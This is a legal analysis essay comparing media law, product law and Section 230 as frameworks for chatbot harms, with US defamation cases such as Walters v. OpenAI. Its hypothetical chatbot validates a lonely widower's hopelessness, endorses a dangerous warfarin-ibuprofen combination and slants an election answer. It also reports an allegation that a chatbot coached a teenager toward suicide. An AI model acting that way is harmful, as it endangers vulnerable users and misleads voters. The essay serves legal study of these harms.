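# Media Law or Product Law for Chatbots: Which Framework Fits Conversational AI

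## What media law and product law each demand

Conversational AI, or a chatbot, is a service that uses a language model to reply to users' messages. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, the best-known example, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). When a reply hurts somebody, a court could draw on two old bodies of law. Media law governs newspapers, broadcasters and others who put words before the public. Product law governs companies that make and sell goods, and its cases depend on whether the goods were safe. A chatbot looks a little like the subject of each, because it puts words in front of people and, like other goods, is designed, tested and offered to the public by a company.

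In a hypothetical example, Martin, a widower who lives alone, opens a chatbot a week before a general election. He asks whether the builder next door is any good, and the reply includes a false claim that the man was convicted in 2019 of defrauding customers. Martin takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The reply describes the combination as safe, although the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. He then writes that he has talked to nobody else since his wife died and sees little point in going on. He has used the chatbot every night for months, and the reply supports his view that his children have let him down and describes his hopelessness as reasonable. Last, he asks which party would do more for hospitals. The reply gives one party's plan in the party's own words and the other's mostly through its critics' objections.

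These four harms differ in who suffers and in the evidence a court would need. The false statement about a third party hurts a neighbour who was not in the conversation and may never hear of it. A false statement that a model generates and presents as fact is called a hallucination. The bad advice hurts Martin, and a pharmacist could check it in a minute. The injury from the relationship is harder to identify, because each reply might look kind while the damage builds up over months. A chatbot designed or used to sustain a personal relationship is called a companion chatbot. The influence on public opinion does Martin no harm he could sue over. Every sentence about hospitals may be true, and any harm comes from thousands of voters receiving the same slant.

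The evidence for these harms is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes invented facts and misleading advice as established failures of current systems. It puts the number of people using companion apps in the tens of millions and reports signs of growing loneliness in a small minority of them. Experiments have found AI-written material as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, but documented manipulation outside the laboratory is not yet widespread.

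### How a chatbot composes a reply

Up to four things go into a reply: a trained model, the company's instructions, the user's prompt and sometimes pages from the web.

To make the model, developers run huge amounts of text through a neural network, a program made of adjustable numerical connections. The network predicts the next word, and training corrects the connections when the prediction is wrong. *More than Words* (Migliorini, 2024) explains to lawyers that the resulting model turns words into numbers, calculates the most suitable next word, and repeats this for the whole answer. That calculation does not include checking whether the builder has a criminal record. Developers then refine the model, often by rewarding the replies that human reviewers prefer.

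The company adds instructions, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI ranks them. Its own hard rules come first, and neither the user nor an outside developer building on the model can override them. Defaults, such as tone, rank lower, and a user can change them by asking. OpenAI also pledges that in its own products it will never use system messages, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity. The pledge is directly relevant to Martin's election question, since one line in a system message could bias every answer on a subject.

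The prompt includes Martin's latest message and usually the earlier ones, so messages from months of lonely evenings can shape the reply. Some chatbots also use web retrieval, which means they fetch pages while answering and write the reply partly from them. An error can then come from the page or from the model's paraphrase of it.

All this happens in seconds, and no editor at the company reads the reply before Martin does. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free-speech organisation FIRE, Tone (2026) contrasts this with a newspaper, which can review every sentence before it runs. Filters block some replies, but they are software too. OpenAI concedes that no training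 process can cover every situation, and the same question can produce different answers on different occasions. The company decides what kind of reply its system will tend to give by choosing the training text, rewards, instructions and filters, but nobody there chose the sentence about the builder.

### Media law

Publisher liability is legal responsibility for a statement as one's own. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) explains that a newspaper is liable for defamatory words and quotations because it decides which ones to print. Under section 1 of the UK's Defamation Act 1996, an author originates a statement, an editor is responsible for its content or for the decision to publish it, and a publisher issues material to the public as a business. The company behind Martin's chatbot is certainly a business, but it is much less obvious whether it originated the sentence about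 the builder or issued a private reply "to the public".

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must prove four things, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*: that a factual claim was false and defamatory, that it was published to someone other than the person it was about, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage resulted. Publication is probably the easier element to prove in chatbot cases. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls, so a chatbot's reply to a single user can count. Fault is harder to prove because the doctrine presumes an identifiable human speaker with a state of mind to examine.

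Broadcasters, which transmit programmes to the public, have heavier duties. They commonly need a licence, and a regulator can fine them or take the licence away. Some also have a framing duty, which is a legal duty about how they present an issue. British law, for example, requires broadcasters to show due impartiality. A framing duty could apply to the hospital answer even if every sentence in it were true, and no voter would have to prove a loss.

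EU media law places duties on whoever has editorial responsibility, meaning effective control over the selection and organisation of what a media service offers. Other rules use ownership limits, prominence duties and risk assessments to protect plurality, the public's access to many independent sources and viewpoints. Dutkiewicz, Krack and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Media* that online platforms already take on some functions of traditional media when they decide which news to promote or demote. A chatbot that condenses ten articles into a paragraph arguably goes further, since the reader may never open them.

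Media law protects publishers as well as burdening them, and the protection matters most for bad advice. Tone recounts that in 1988 two people foraged with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms it identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. The federal appeals court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books, and it worried that liability would discourage authors from writing about practical subjects. If a court treated Martin's chatbot as a publisher, the builder might have a claim, but Martin might have none for his bleeding from the ibuprofen.

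### Product law

The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, along with other items whose distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Companies that make or sell a defective product may face strict liability for the harm it causes, which, unlike fault-based liability, requires no proof of carelessness or intent. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the 1965 rule that made sellers liable even when they had "exercised all possible care".

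The Restatement of 1998 recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the hairline crack that makes one bottle explode.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, present in every unit, where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk.
- A warning defect is the absence of reasonable instructions or warnings about such a risk.

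Martin's ibuprofen answer is hard to place among them. It departs from what the company wanted, which sounds like a manufacturing defect, and a published rulebook such as OpenAI's might serve as the blueprint. But no single unit was faulty, since the same model that gave Martin the wrong answer may give the next user the right one. A design claim seems to fit better, because the company could have had the system check questions about drug combinations against a medical database, say, or decline to answer them. In a warning claim, the question would be whether a general notice that chatbots make mistakes is enough for a man on warfarin.

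How strict the liability is also depends on the type of defect claimed. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how courts built the strict rule around manufacturing defects and then softened it for design and warning defects. Most American courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits and test warnings for reasonableness, which is close to asking whether the company was careful. Tone objects to product liability for chatbots partly because it dispenses with fault, but that objection is weaker against design claims because the test for those is already close to fault.

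His other objection is about whether words are a product at all. The *Winter* court distinguished the paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. Bexis (2023), on a blog for drug and device lawyers, quotes the Restatement's commentary that courts have refused strict liability where the complaint concerns the information and not the physical medium. Sharkey would drop tangibility and ask instead whether something exposes society to grave, widespread harm, a test she thinks AI meets because of its scale. Tone answers that a reader can weigh an idea, whereas a driver cannot inspect an accelerator. That is persuasive for a political pamphlet but less so for Martin, who asked about ibuprofen because he couldn't judge the answer. American courts have begun trying to separate a chatbot's design from the content of its words.

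Product law can also act before anyone is hurt. American regulators review drugs and medical devices before sale, and Sharkey wants a similar combination of early review and later lawsuits for AI. In the EU, a health chatbot may count as a medical device. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and Koščík, 2026) examines three functions (answering health questions, monitoring recovery and encouraging patients to keep to their treatment) and identifies ten design considerations that affect how the rules apply. The obligations can be onerous, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says they apply only to products that the developer intends for diagnosis or treatment, and finds that chatbot users have only limited protection overall. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to answer a question about warfarin could well fall outside the medical device rules.

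### Services and intermediaries

The law has two more categories between media and products. One is services, meaning work done for someone, which American courts judge by reasonable care. Sharkey lists physicians, accountants, architects and travel agents among those whom courts have exempted from strict liability. Their clients must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused.

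Duty is the difficult part for a chatbot. Tone accepts that a psychiatrist owes a duty to a patient, but compares a chatbot to a stranger giving advice. Tone cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the man owed him no duty, since a sane adult can disregard what he hears. The comparison works reasonably well for a question about a leaky roof, but badly for Martin's despair, because strangers do not keep a person company every night for months.

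An intermediary is a company that carries or stores other people's content and is shielded from some or all liability for it. The classic example is the telephone company, which doesn't know what callers say. The protection varies by country. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The British statute of 1996 gives weaker protection, because a company that was not the author, editor or publisher must also show that it took reasonable care and had no reason to believe it was contributing to a defamatory statement. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, treats the application of Section 230 to generative AI as an open question. The difficulty is that no other person wrote the sentence about the builder.

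### Which framework fits

Whether any of these categories suits a chatbot depends on five questions, and the first is who is responsible. One company may train the model and another may use it to build a customer-service chatbot, while the false sentence comes from a web page that neither of them wrote. Under product law, makers of components can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, whereas a defamation claim requires identifying a speaker.

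The rule may not reach all four harms. Most of the current litigation concerns advice and relationships. Tone cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States, including one by a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism and one by a father who alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son towards suicide. A slanted election answer gives nobody a comparable injury to sue over.

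Damages compensate Martin or the builder after the harm is done. A correction, the traditional remedy against a newspaper, works badly for a chatbot that can repeat the same falsehood to the next person who asks. Sharkey values product suits partly because they force companies to reveal what they know about risks and to keep testing after release. Regulators can demand changes earlier, through a licence or a review before sale, if they know enough to ask for the right ones.

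In the United States, a rule's effects on lawful speech can also decide whether it survives. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, courts there have treated a damages award for speech as an act of the state, subject to the First Amendment. Tone fears that broad liability would lead developers to block whole subjects, starting with the practical help that people find most useful. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, expects courts applying existing doctrine to protect most AI-generated content and to strike down duties on platforms to disclose or rearrange content, as compelled speech or interference with editorial judgment, though she regards that outcome as a failure of the doctrine. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, takes a middle position, judging a rule by its aim and by how its enforcement would affect speech. Brown (2026),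 in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that users' right to receive information may make some forms of chatbot regulation illegitimate.

Finally, someone has to apply the rule to billions of private replies that may all differ. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly requests for information or help with a text. The collections are not a representative sample, but if only one ChatGPT message in a hundred touched on politics, there would be about 25 million such messages a day at mid-2025 volume. A regulator who suspects a broadcaster of bias can watch the same programme everyone else saw, but to check a chatbot, they would have to ask it the hospital question many times, in many wordings, or obtain the company's records of conversations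 that users believed were private.

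## Section 230 and text written by a machine

An American company sued over its chatbot's reply may try to end the case early by invoking Section 230, the law that normally prevents Americans from suing Facebook over a neighbour's post. If the law also covers text that a company's own model composed, the builder whom Martin's chatbot called a fraudster may lose before the court considers whether media law or product law applies.

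### The problem Congress was solving

Before 1996, American defamation law treated companies that handled other people's words differently depending on how much they controlled and knew about the content. A newspaper was legally responsible for everything it printed, while a bookshop or newsstand, which lawyers call a distributor, was responsible only if it knew or had reason to know that something it sold was defamatory. Two New York courts then had to decide how to classify online services.

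In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the online service CompuServe carried a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded without CompuServe reviewing it first. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor with no reason to know about the disputed statements, and the claim failed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial message board accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy had content rules, software that screened for offensive language and volunteers who could delete messages. The court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for the post. Moderating its boards therefore exposed Prodigy to liability that CompuServe avoided by not reviewing the newsletter.

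In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli traces the statute to this conflict. The statute's central sentence bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". A companion provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the central sentence as ruling out distributor liability too, so a service stays protected even after it is told that a post is false. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

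### The test, element by element

Courts protect a company under Section 230(c)(1) only when it provides an "interactive computer service", the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from someone else.

A chatbot company probably meets the service condition easily. The definition covers systems that give multiple users access to a computer server, and makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The word "digest" is important when a chatbot summarises web pages.

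The publisher condition depends on the duty that the plaintiff says the company broke. If the company could meet that duty only by checking, changing or removing someone else's post, the claim treats it as a publisher, whatever the plaintiff calls the claim. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, barred her claim that Yahoo was careless in leaving them up, but let her pursue Yahoo for breaking a promise to take them down. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because they were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product.

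Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view in April 2026, when it let the state sue Meta over Instagram's design and what Meta had told consumers about the app's safety. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, faults the court for starting from the statute's plain language after more than a thousand decisions had interpreted it. He worries that almost any complaint about content can be rewritten as a complaint about design.

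Generative AI causes the most trouble for the remaining condition, that the information come from somebody else. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because partial responsibility is enough, one text can have several providers, and a company that is one of them cannot claim that the text came only from others.

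The word "development" could cover almost any help a website gives if taken literally. The Ninth Circuit narrowed it in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children when they registered, and the site used the answers to filter listings. Fair-housing groups sued, alleging unlawful discrimination. The court denied immunity for the compulsory questions and the filtering because the company had built the alleged illegality into the site. It granted immunity for an open-ended comment box, even though some of the comments were discriminatory.

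Under the resulting "material contribution" test, a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The judges gave the example of a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork. An operator who corrects the message's spelling keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" loses it.

### One accusation, three kinds of reply

Suppose first that a user of a local forum wrote that the builder was convicted of fraud in 2019. Martin's chatbot finds the post through web retrieval and reproduces it word for word, naming the forum. The forum user supplied the accusation and the company only passed it on, much as a search engine displays a line from a page. Goldman notes in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that the immunity can apply to verbatim republication. The company probably wins if the quotation is accurate, but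 if the model garbles it, the forum user did not provide the altered words.

A chatbot may also read several pages and summarise them in its own words. Two appeals courts have considered simpler versions of this. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result joined parts of two neighbouring legal entries, so that a man's name followed words about indecency with a child. The court held Google immune because its software had only excerpted and reformatted what others wrote. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another court held search engines immune after they turned fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map.

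A faithful summary of the forum post arguably deserves the same treatment, because the forum user would still be the source of the falsehood. The argument weakens as the model adds more. If one page says that customers complained about the builder and another reports the conviction of a different man with the same surname, a reply that merges them makes an accusation that neither page contained. This is equivalent to deleting the word "not" from someone else's sentence. The company could still cite *O'Kroley*, but in that case Google's software had not changed the words.

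In the last version, there is no forum post and no conviction, and the model makes up the accusation. The company's position is weakest here because only its system supplied the falsehood that makes the statement defamatory. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues against immunity only where the plaintiff can prove that the false information existed nowhere before. That may be hard to prove, since the company holds the training text and the record of which pages the system fetched. A plaintiff might need discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to learn whether the system made up the accusation.

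### The dispute over authorship

Supporters of immunity argue that a chatbot's output originates with third parties. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, published in The Regulatory Review, collects several of their arguments. Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, reasons that chatbots are interactive computer services whose output stems from users' prompts and other third-party input, and that courts have long resolved doubtful cases in favour of immunity. Veronica Arias of the University of Pennsylvania argues that although developers train their models, all the content comes from third parties, so the platform is not a speaker. Shaheen thinks the statute's language protects the companies, but he calls the result overbroad and harmful and would require them to take preventive measures to qualify for the protection.

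The origin argument does not easily account for the invented conviction, because the model got its words from other people but none of them said that this builder defrauded anyone. Volokh answers, and the Daily Journal repeats, that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered before. A journalist who learned English from other people's books is still the author of her articles.

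Blaming the user's prompt is a weaker defense when the prompt contained no accusation, as when Martin asked whether the builder was any good. It is stronger when a user orders the chatbot to write a fake news story about the builder's crimes, or works around the safeguards to get one. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), for *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that liability is hard to justify when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Even so, the statute's phrase "in part" means that a user's authorship does not automatically cancel the company's. Miers expects the law will eventually need a new immunity for mixed authorship.

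The companies can also point to decisions about recommendation software. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares Facebook's promotion of users' posts to a newspaper editor's choice of where to place a story, and notes that the Ninth Circuit protected group recommendations and notifications as content-neutral features. But the comparison depends on Facebook not having created the posts, whereas a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction has created that content. Miers argues that chatbots express their developers' own editorial framing, which would make the developers at least partial creators. If the companies call a reply their own expression to claim free-speech protection, they weaken their argument that someone else provided it.

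Brown also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the separate "information content provider". Google cannot predict everything its Gemini model will write, so perhaps Gemini is the speaker. Volokh objects that immunity on this basis would leave a libelled person with no recourse "against anyone". The definition also covers only a "person or entity", and as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out, a model is not a legal person.

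### The authors and Justice Gorsuch

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both rejected immunity for chatbots. Cox, a former Republican congressman, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content, so when ChatGPT creates something illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told the newspaper that the law protects hosting and organising users' speech and has nothing to do with shielding companies from the consequences of their own products.

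Courts interpret the text that Congress passed and are not bound by what legislators say about it 27 years later. Cox's version of the rule is also stricter than the one judges apply. A service can contribute a lot to a post by trimming or reformatting it and stay immune, as long as it did not contribute to what makes the post illegal. His statement fits the invented accusation well but does little to settle whether accurate summaries are immune.

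In February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so would not be protected. He offered this as an assumption leading to a question about recommendations, though people often cite it as a sign of how the Court would rule. The Court later resolved the case without interpreting Section 230.

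His wording borrows verbs from the statute's definition of software providers, which gives the other side an argument, because a chatbot that condenses ten pages is arguably digesting them. The reply is that those verbs describe which companies count as services, while a separate definition determines who created the information, so a company can be both a service and an author.

### Small firms and the cost of a lawsuit

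Other defenders of immunity worry more about the cost of litigation than about authorship. In the Roommates.com case, the Ninth Circuit warned that without a strong immunity, websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning a mass of small lawsuits. Cistulli applies this to start-ups that build generative AI into their products. She argues that a large company can pay lawyers for years, but a small one may drop the product, which would concentrate the market. She proposes obligations that scale with the system's risk and the company's size, along with supervised settings where young firms can experiment. Brown also expects some smaller companies to judge the legal risks too great.

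The concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for a limit on costs or damages than for a complete bar. The builder loses the same customers whether the chatbot's owner has ten employees or a hundred thousand. In addition, many small firms rent a model from a large developer, and a rule could put more of the burden on that developer.

The Ninth Circuit has since made it harder for companies to end lawsuits early. In *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, it held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230, reasoning that the statute is a defence against liability and gives no right to avoid a lawsuit. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's whole value was that it let courts dismiss bad cases early. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms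 That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicts long, costly suits for both large and small services. The ruling governs federal courts in the western states. In the Massachusetts case, by contrast, the state's highest court had agreed to hear Meta's appeal on Section 230 before any trial.

### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have denied Section 230 immunity to a chatbot, though coverage of recent rulings can suggest otherwise. The rulings that people cite either concern something other than a chatbot or rest on law other than Section 230.

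The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on March 24, 2026, by Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco. Investors had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads for a Chinese penny stock, part of a scheme in which scammers push up a share price and then sell. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. Meta invoked Section 230. The judge responded that the scammers provided the inspiration, but the language "is still the creation of Meta", according to Goldman (2026) in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

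Seeborg relied partly on *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier case over scam advertisements in which the court accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance could be enough of a contribution. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to exclude anything new that a model writes, so that the immunity would protect only verbatim copies of what users or websites supplied. Most chatbot replies would then fall outside the immunity. But *Bouck* was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no one had yet proved what the tool wrote.

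On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which also concerned scam investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but they did not adequately allege that Meta had helped to write them. The scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, so Section 230 applied. The law firm Finnegan notes that the judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and that they may be able to use *Bouck* as a guide. The two decisions, neither of which involved a conversation with a chatbot, are consistent because a company may lose its immunity when its software composes a scammer's advertisement, but not when it only spreads one.

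Courts have mostly applied ordinary defamation law in cases that involve chatbots. A Georgia court applied ordinary principles of fault and damages when it ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes a decision based on ordinary defamation precedents and reports no ruling on Section 230. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You*, use Starbuck's case to explain why they think the statute offers AI-generated content no protection, but the judge did not hold this.

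Companies have not been eager to test the Section 230 defence. In October 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) quoted an expert who observed that the companion-chatbot company Character.AI had not claimed it. OpenAI, however, has argued that the statute bars the claims of the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, as 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, but it shows that the Institute for Security and Technology goes too far in stating that nobody has ever materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text.

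A ruling may come from the same group of cases. In February 2026 a California state court put twelve suits against OpenAI under common management, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still listed Section 230 among the defences that companies might raise. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. A federal suit by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned their photos into sexual images, could also test the limits of the immunity, though for pictures, not text.

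### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending Section 230. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity from any claim where the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

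The word "involved" made the bill very broad. Martin's chatbot would have lost its protection even for an exact quotation from the forum, while a search engine that displayed the same line without generative AI would have kept it. Brown calls a blanket exclusion a big mistake because responsibility depends on the application, the safeguards and what the user asked for, which courts can weigh case by case. Her objection is convincing for quotations and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). It is less convincing for invented facts, where a narrower bill could codify the result that the material contribution test already points to.

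A 2024 proposal in the House of Representatives would have ended Section 230 altogether, for social networks as well as chatbots, unless Congress replaced it. That proposal also lapsed. Scholars disagree about whether to wait for Congress. Arias wants policymakers to lead, so that companies do not find out from a sudden court ruling that they are no longer protected. Alan Rozenshtein, of the University of Minnesota, expects that narrow court rulings would push Congress to clarify its intent.

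### After the immunity

A plaintiff can get past Section 230 with either of two arguments, one leading towards media law and the other towards product law. The builder would argue that the accusation is the company's own information, which is the reasoning behind publisher liability. If the ibuprofen answer poisoned Martin, or the chatbot drew him deeper into despair, he could instead argue that he is suing over an unsafe design and not treating the company as a publisher. The parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* made this second argument.

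Section 230 creates no liability, so a plaintiff who defeats the immunity must still show that the company is liable under some other law. Roommates.com, for example, lost its immunity in 2008 but won in 2012, because the Ninth Circuit concluded that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

The claims in *Bouck* also failed. To avoid Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the false advertisements. In June 2026 Seeborg held that this argument turned their case into one about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a 1998 federal statute bars class actions that bring such claims under state law. He added that if the statements had not mattered to the purchases, the claims would have failed anyway. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July.

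Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar trap. If the builder shows that the company's system wrote the accusation, he still has to prove fault. If Martin argues that the company wrote the ibuprofen answer, the company can raise the publisher's defence that defeated the mushroom foragers in *Winter*. Martin therefore has more reason than the builder to base his claim on the chatbot's design. Section 230 makes no difference to voters who received the slanted answer about hospitals, because they have no claim for it to block, and repealing it would not give them one.

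## American defamation suits over chatbot answers

Even if Section 230 does not protect the company behind Martin's chatbot, the builder still has to win an ordinary defamation claim. Of the four harms, defamation law mainly covers the builder's, because it protects reputations, not users' health or the balance of what voters read.

### What the builder would have to prove

The builder needs a false statement of fact. "He was convicted of fraud in 2019" qualifies because it can be checked against court records, whereas "he is unpleasant to deal with" is an opinion. The statement must also have been published, meaning that someone else received it, and Martin did. If the builder had typed his own name into the chatbot and nobody else had seen the result, he would have no claim, even though that is the obvious way for him to discover the problem.

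The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Limited-purpose public figures, who are prominent in a single controversy, must meet the same standard for statements about that controversy. Justice Clarence Thomas has long criticised the rule, but Techdirt's *Actual malice* reports that in mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that challenged it.

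A private person like the builder usually has to prove only negligence, meaning the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. Volokh notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that the Constitution might allow strict liability when the subject is of purely private concern, though almost all states require negligence in those cases too. An election candidate whom the chatbot falsely accused of taking bribes would have to prove actual malice.

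The last element is damage. Most states let a libel plaintiff recover without proving a financial loss, but on matters of public concern a plaintiff who shows only negligence must prove harm to recover. The builder may find that hard, since customers who read the accusation and hire someone else rarely say why.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American suit over a hallucination to end in a judgment concerned a false summary that ChatGPT gave to one journalist, Fred Riehl. In 2023 Riehl was writing about a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the summary described Mark Walters, a radio host, as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the case, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl asked Alan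 Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, about the claims, was told they were false, and never published them.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason let the case go forward at first, but in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) for three independent reasons.

The judge held that ChatGPT's summary had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had accepted terms that warned of incorrect output and had seen several other disclaimers. ChatGPT had replied that it could not provide the information he wanted, and he knew from experience that it could produce pure fiction. He also admitted that he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

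Judge Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew could hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make the company liable for every error, which would amount to strict liability. OpenAI's expert had testified about the company's precautions, and Walters offered no expert of his own. Cason also found that Walters, who calls himself the "loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights", was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the summary ChatGPT gave Riehl would probably be false.

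Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the summary had caused him no loss, and Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued.

The result was almost inevitable on these facts, so it is a poor guide to other cases. The only reader was a sceptical professional who checked the answer, and the plaintiff lost nothing. Cason also did not rest her decision on publication, so she left open whether a company publishes what its chatbot writes. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman calls the suit bogus but criticises parts of the opinion. He argues that it implies any steps against hallucination rule out actual malice, and that its references to industry standards could lead to expensive disputes about what the industry and its standards are.

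### Wolf River's lost contracts

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has customers who apparently believed the falsehood. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued it. The company blames Google's AI, including AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes above the search results.

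Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and puts its losses at $110 million to $210 million, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. As a local business, it can argue that it is a private figure and needs to prove only negligence. The case has barely begun because the two sides spent months disputing which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court, and in the latest reported ruling, in January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

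### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled that August without a ruling, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025.

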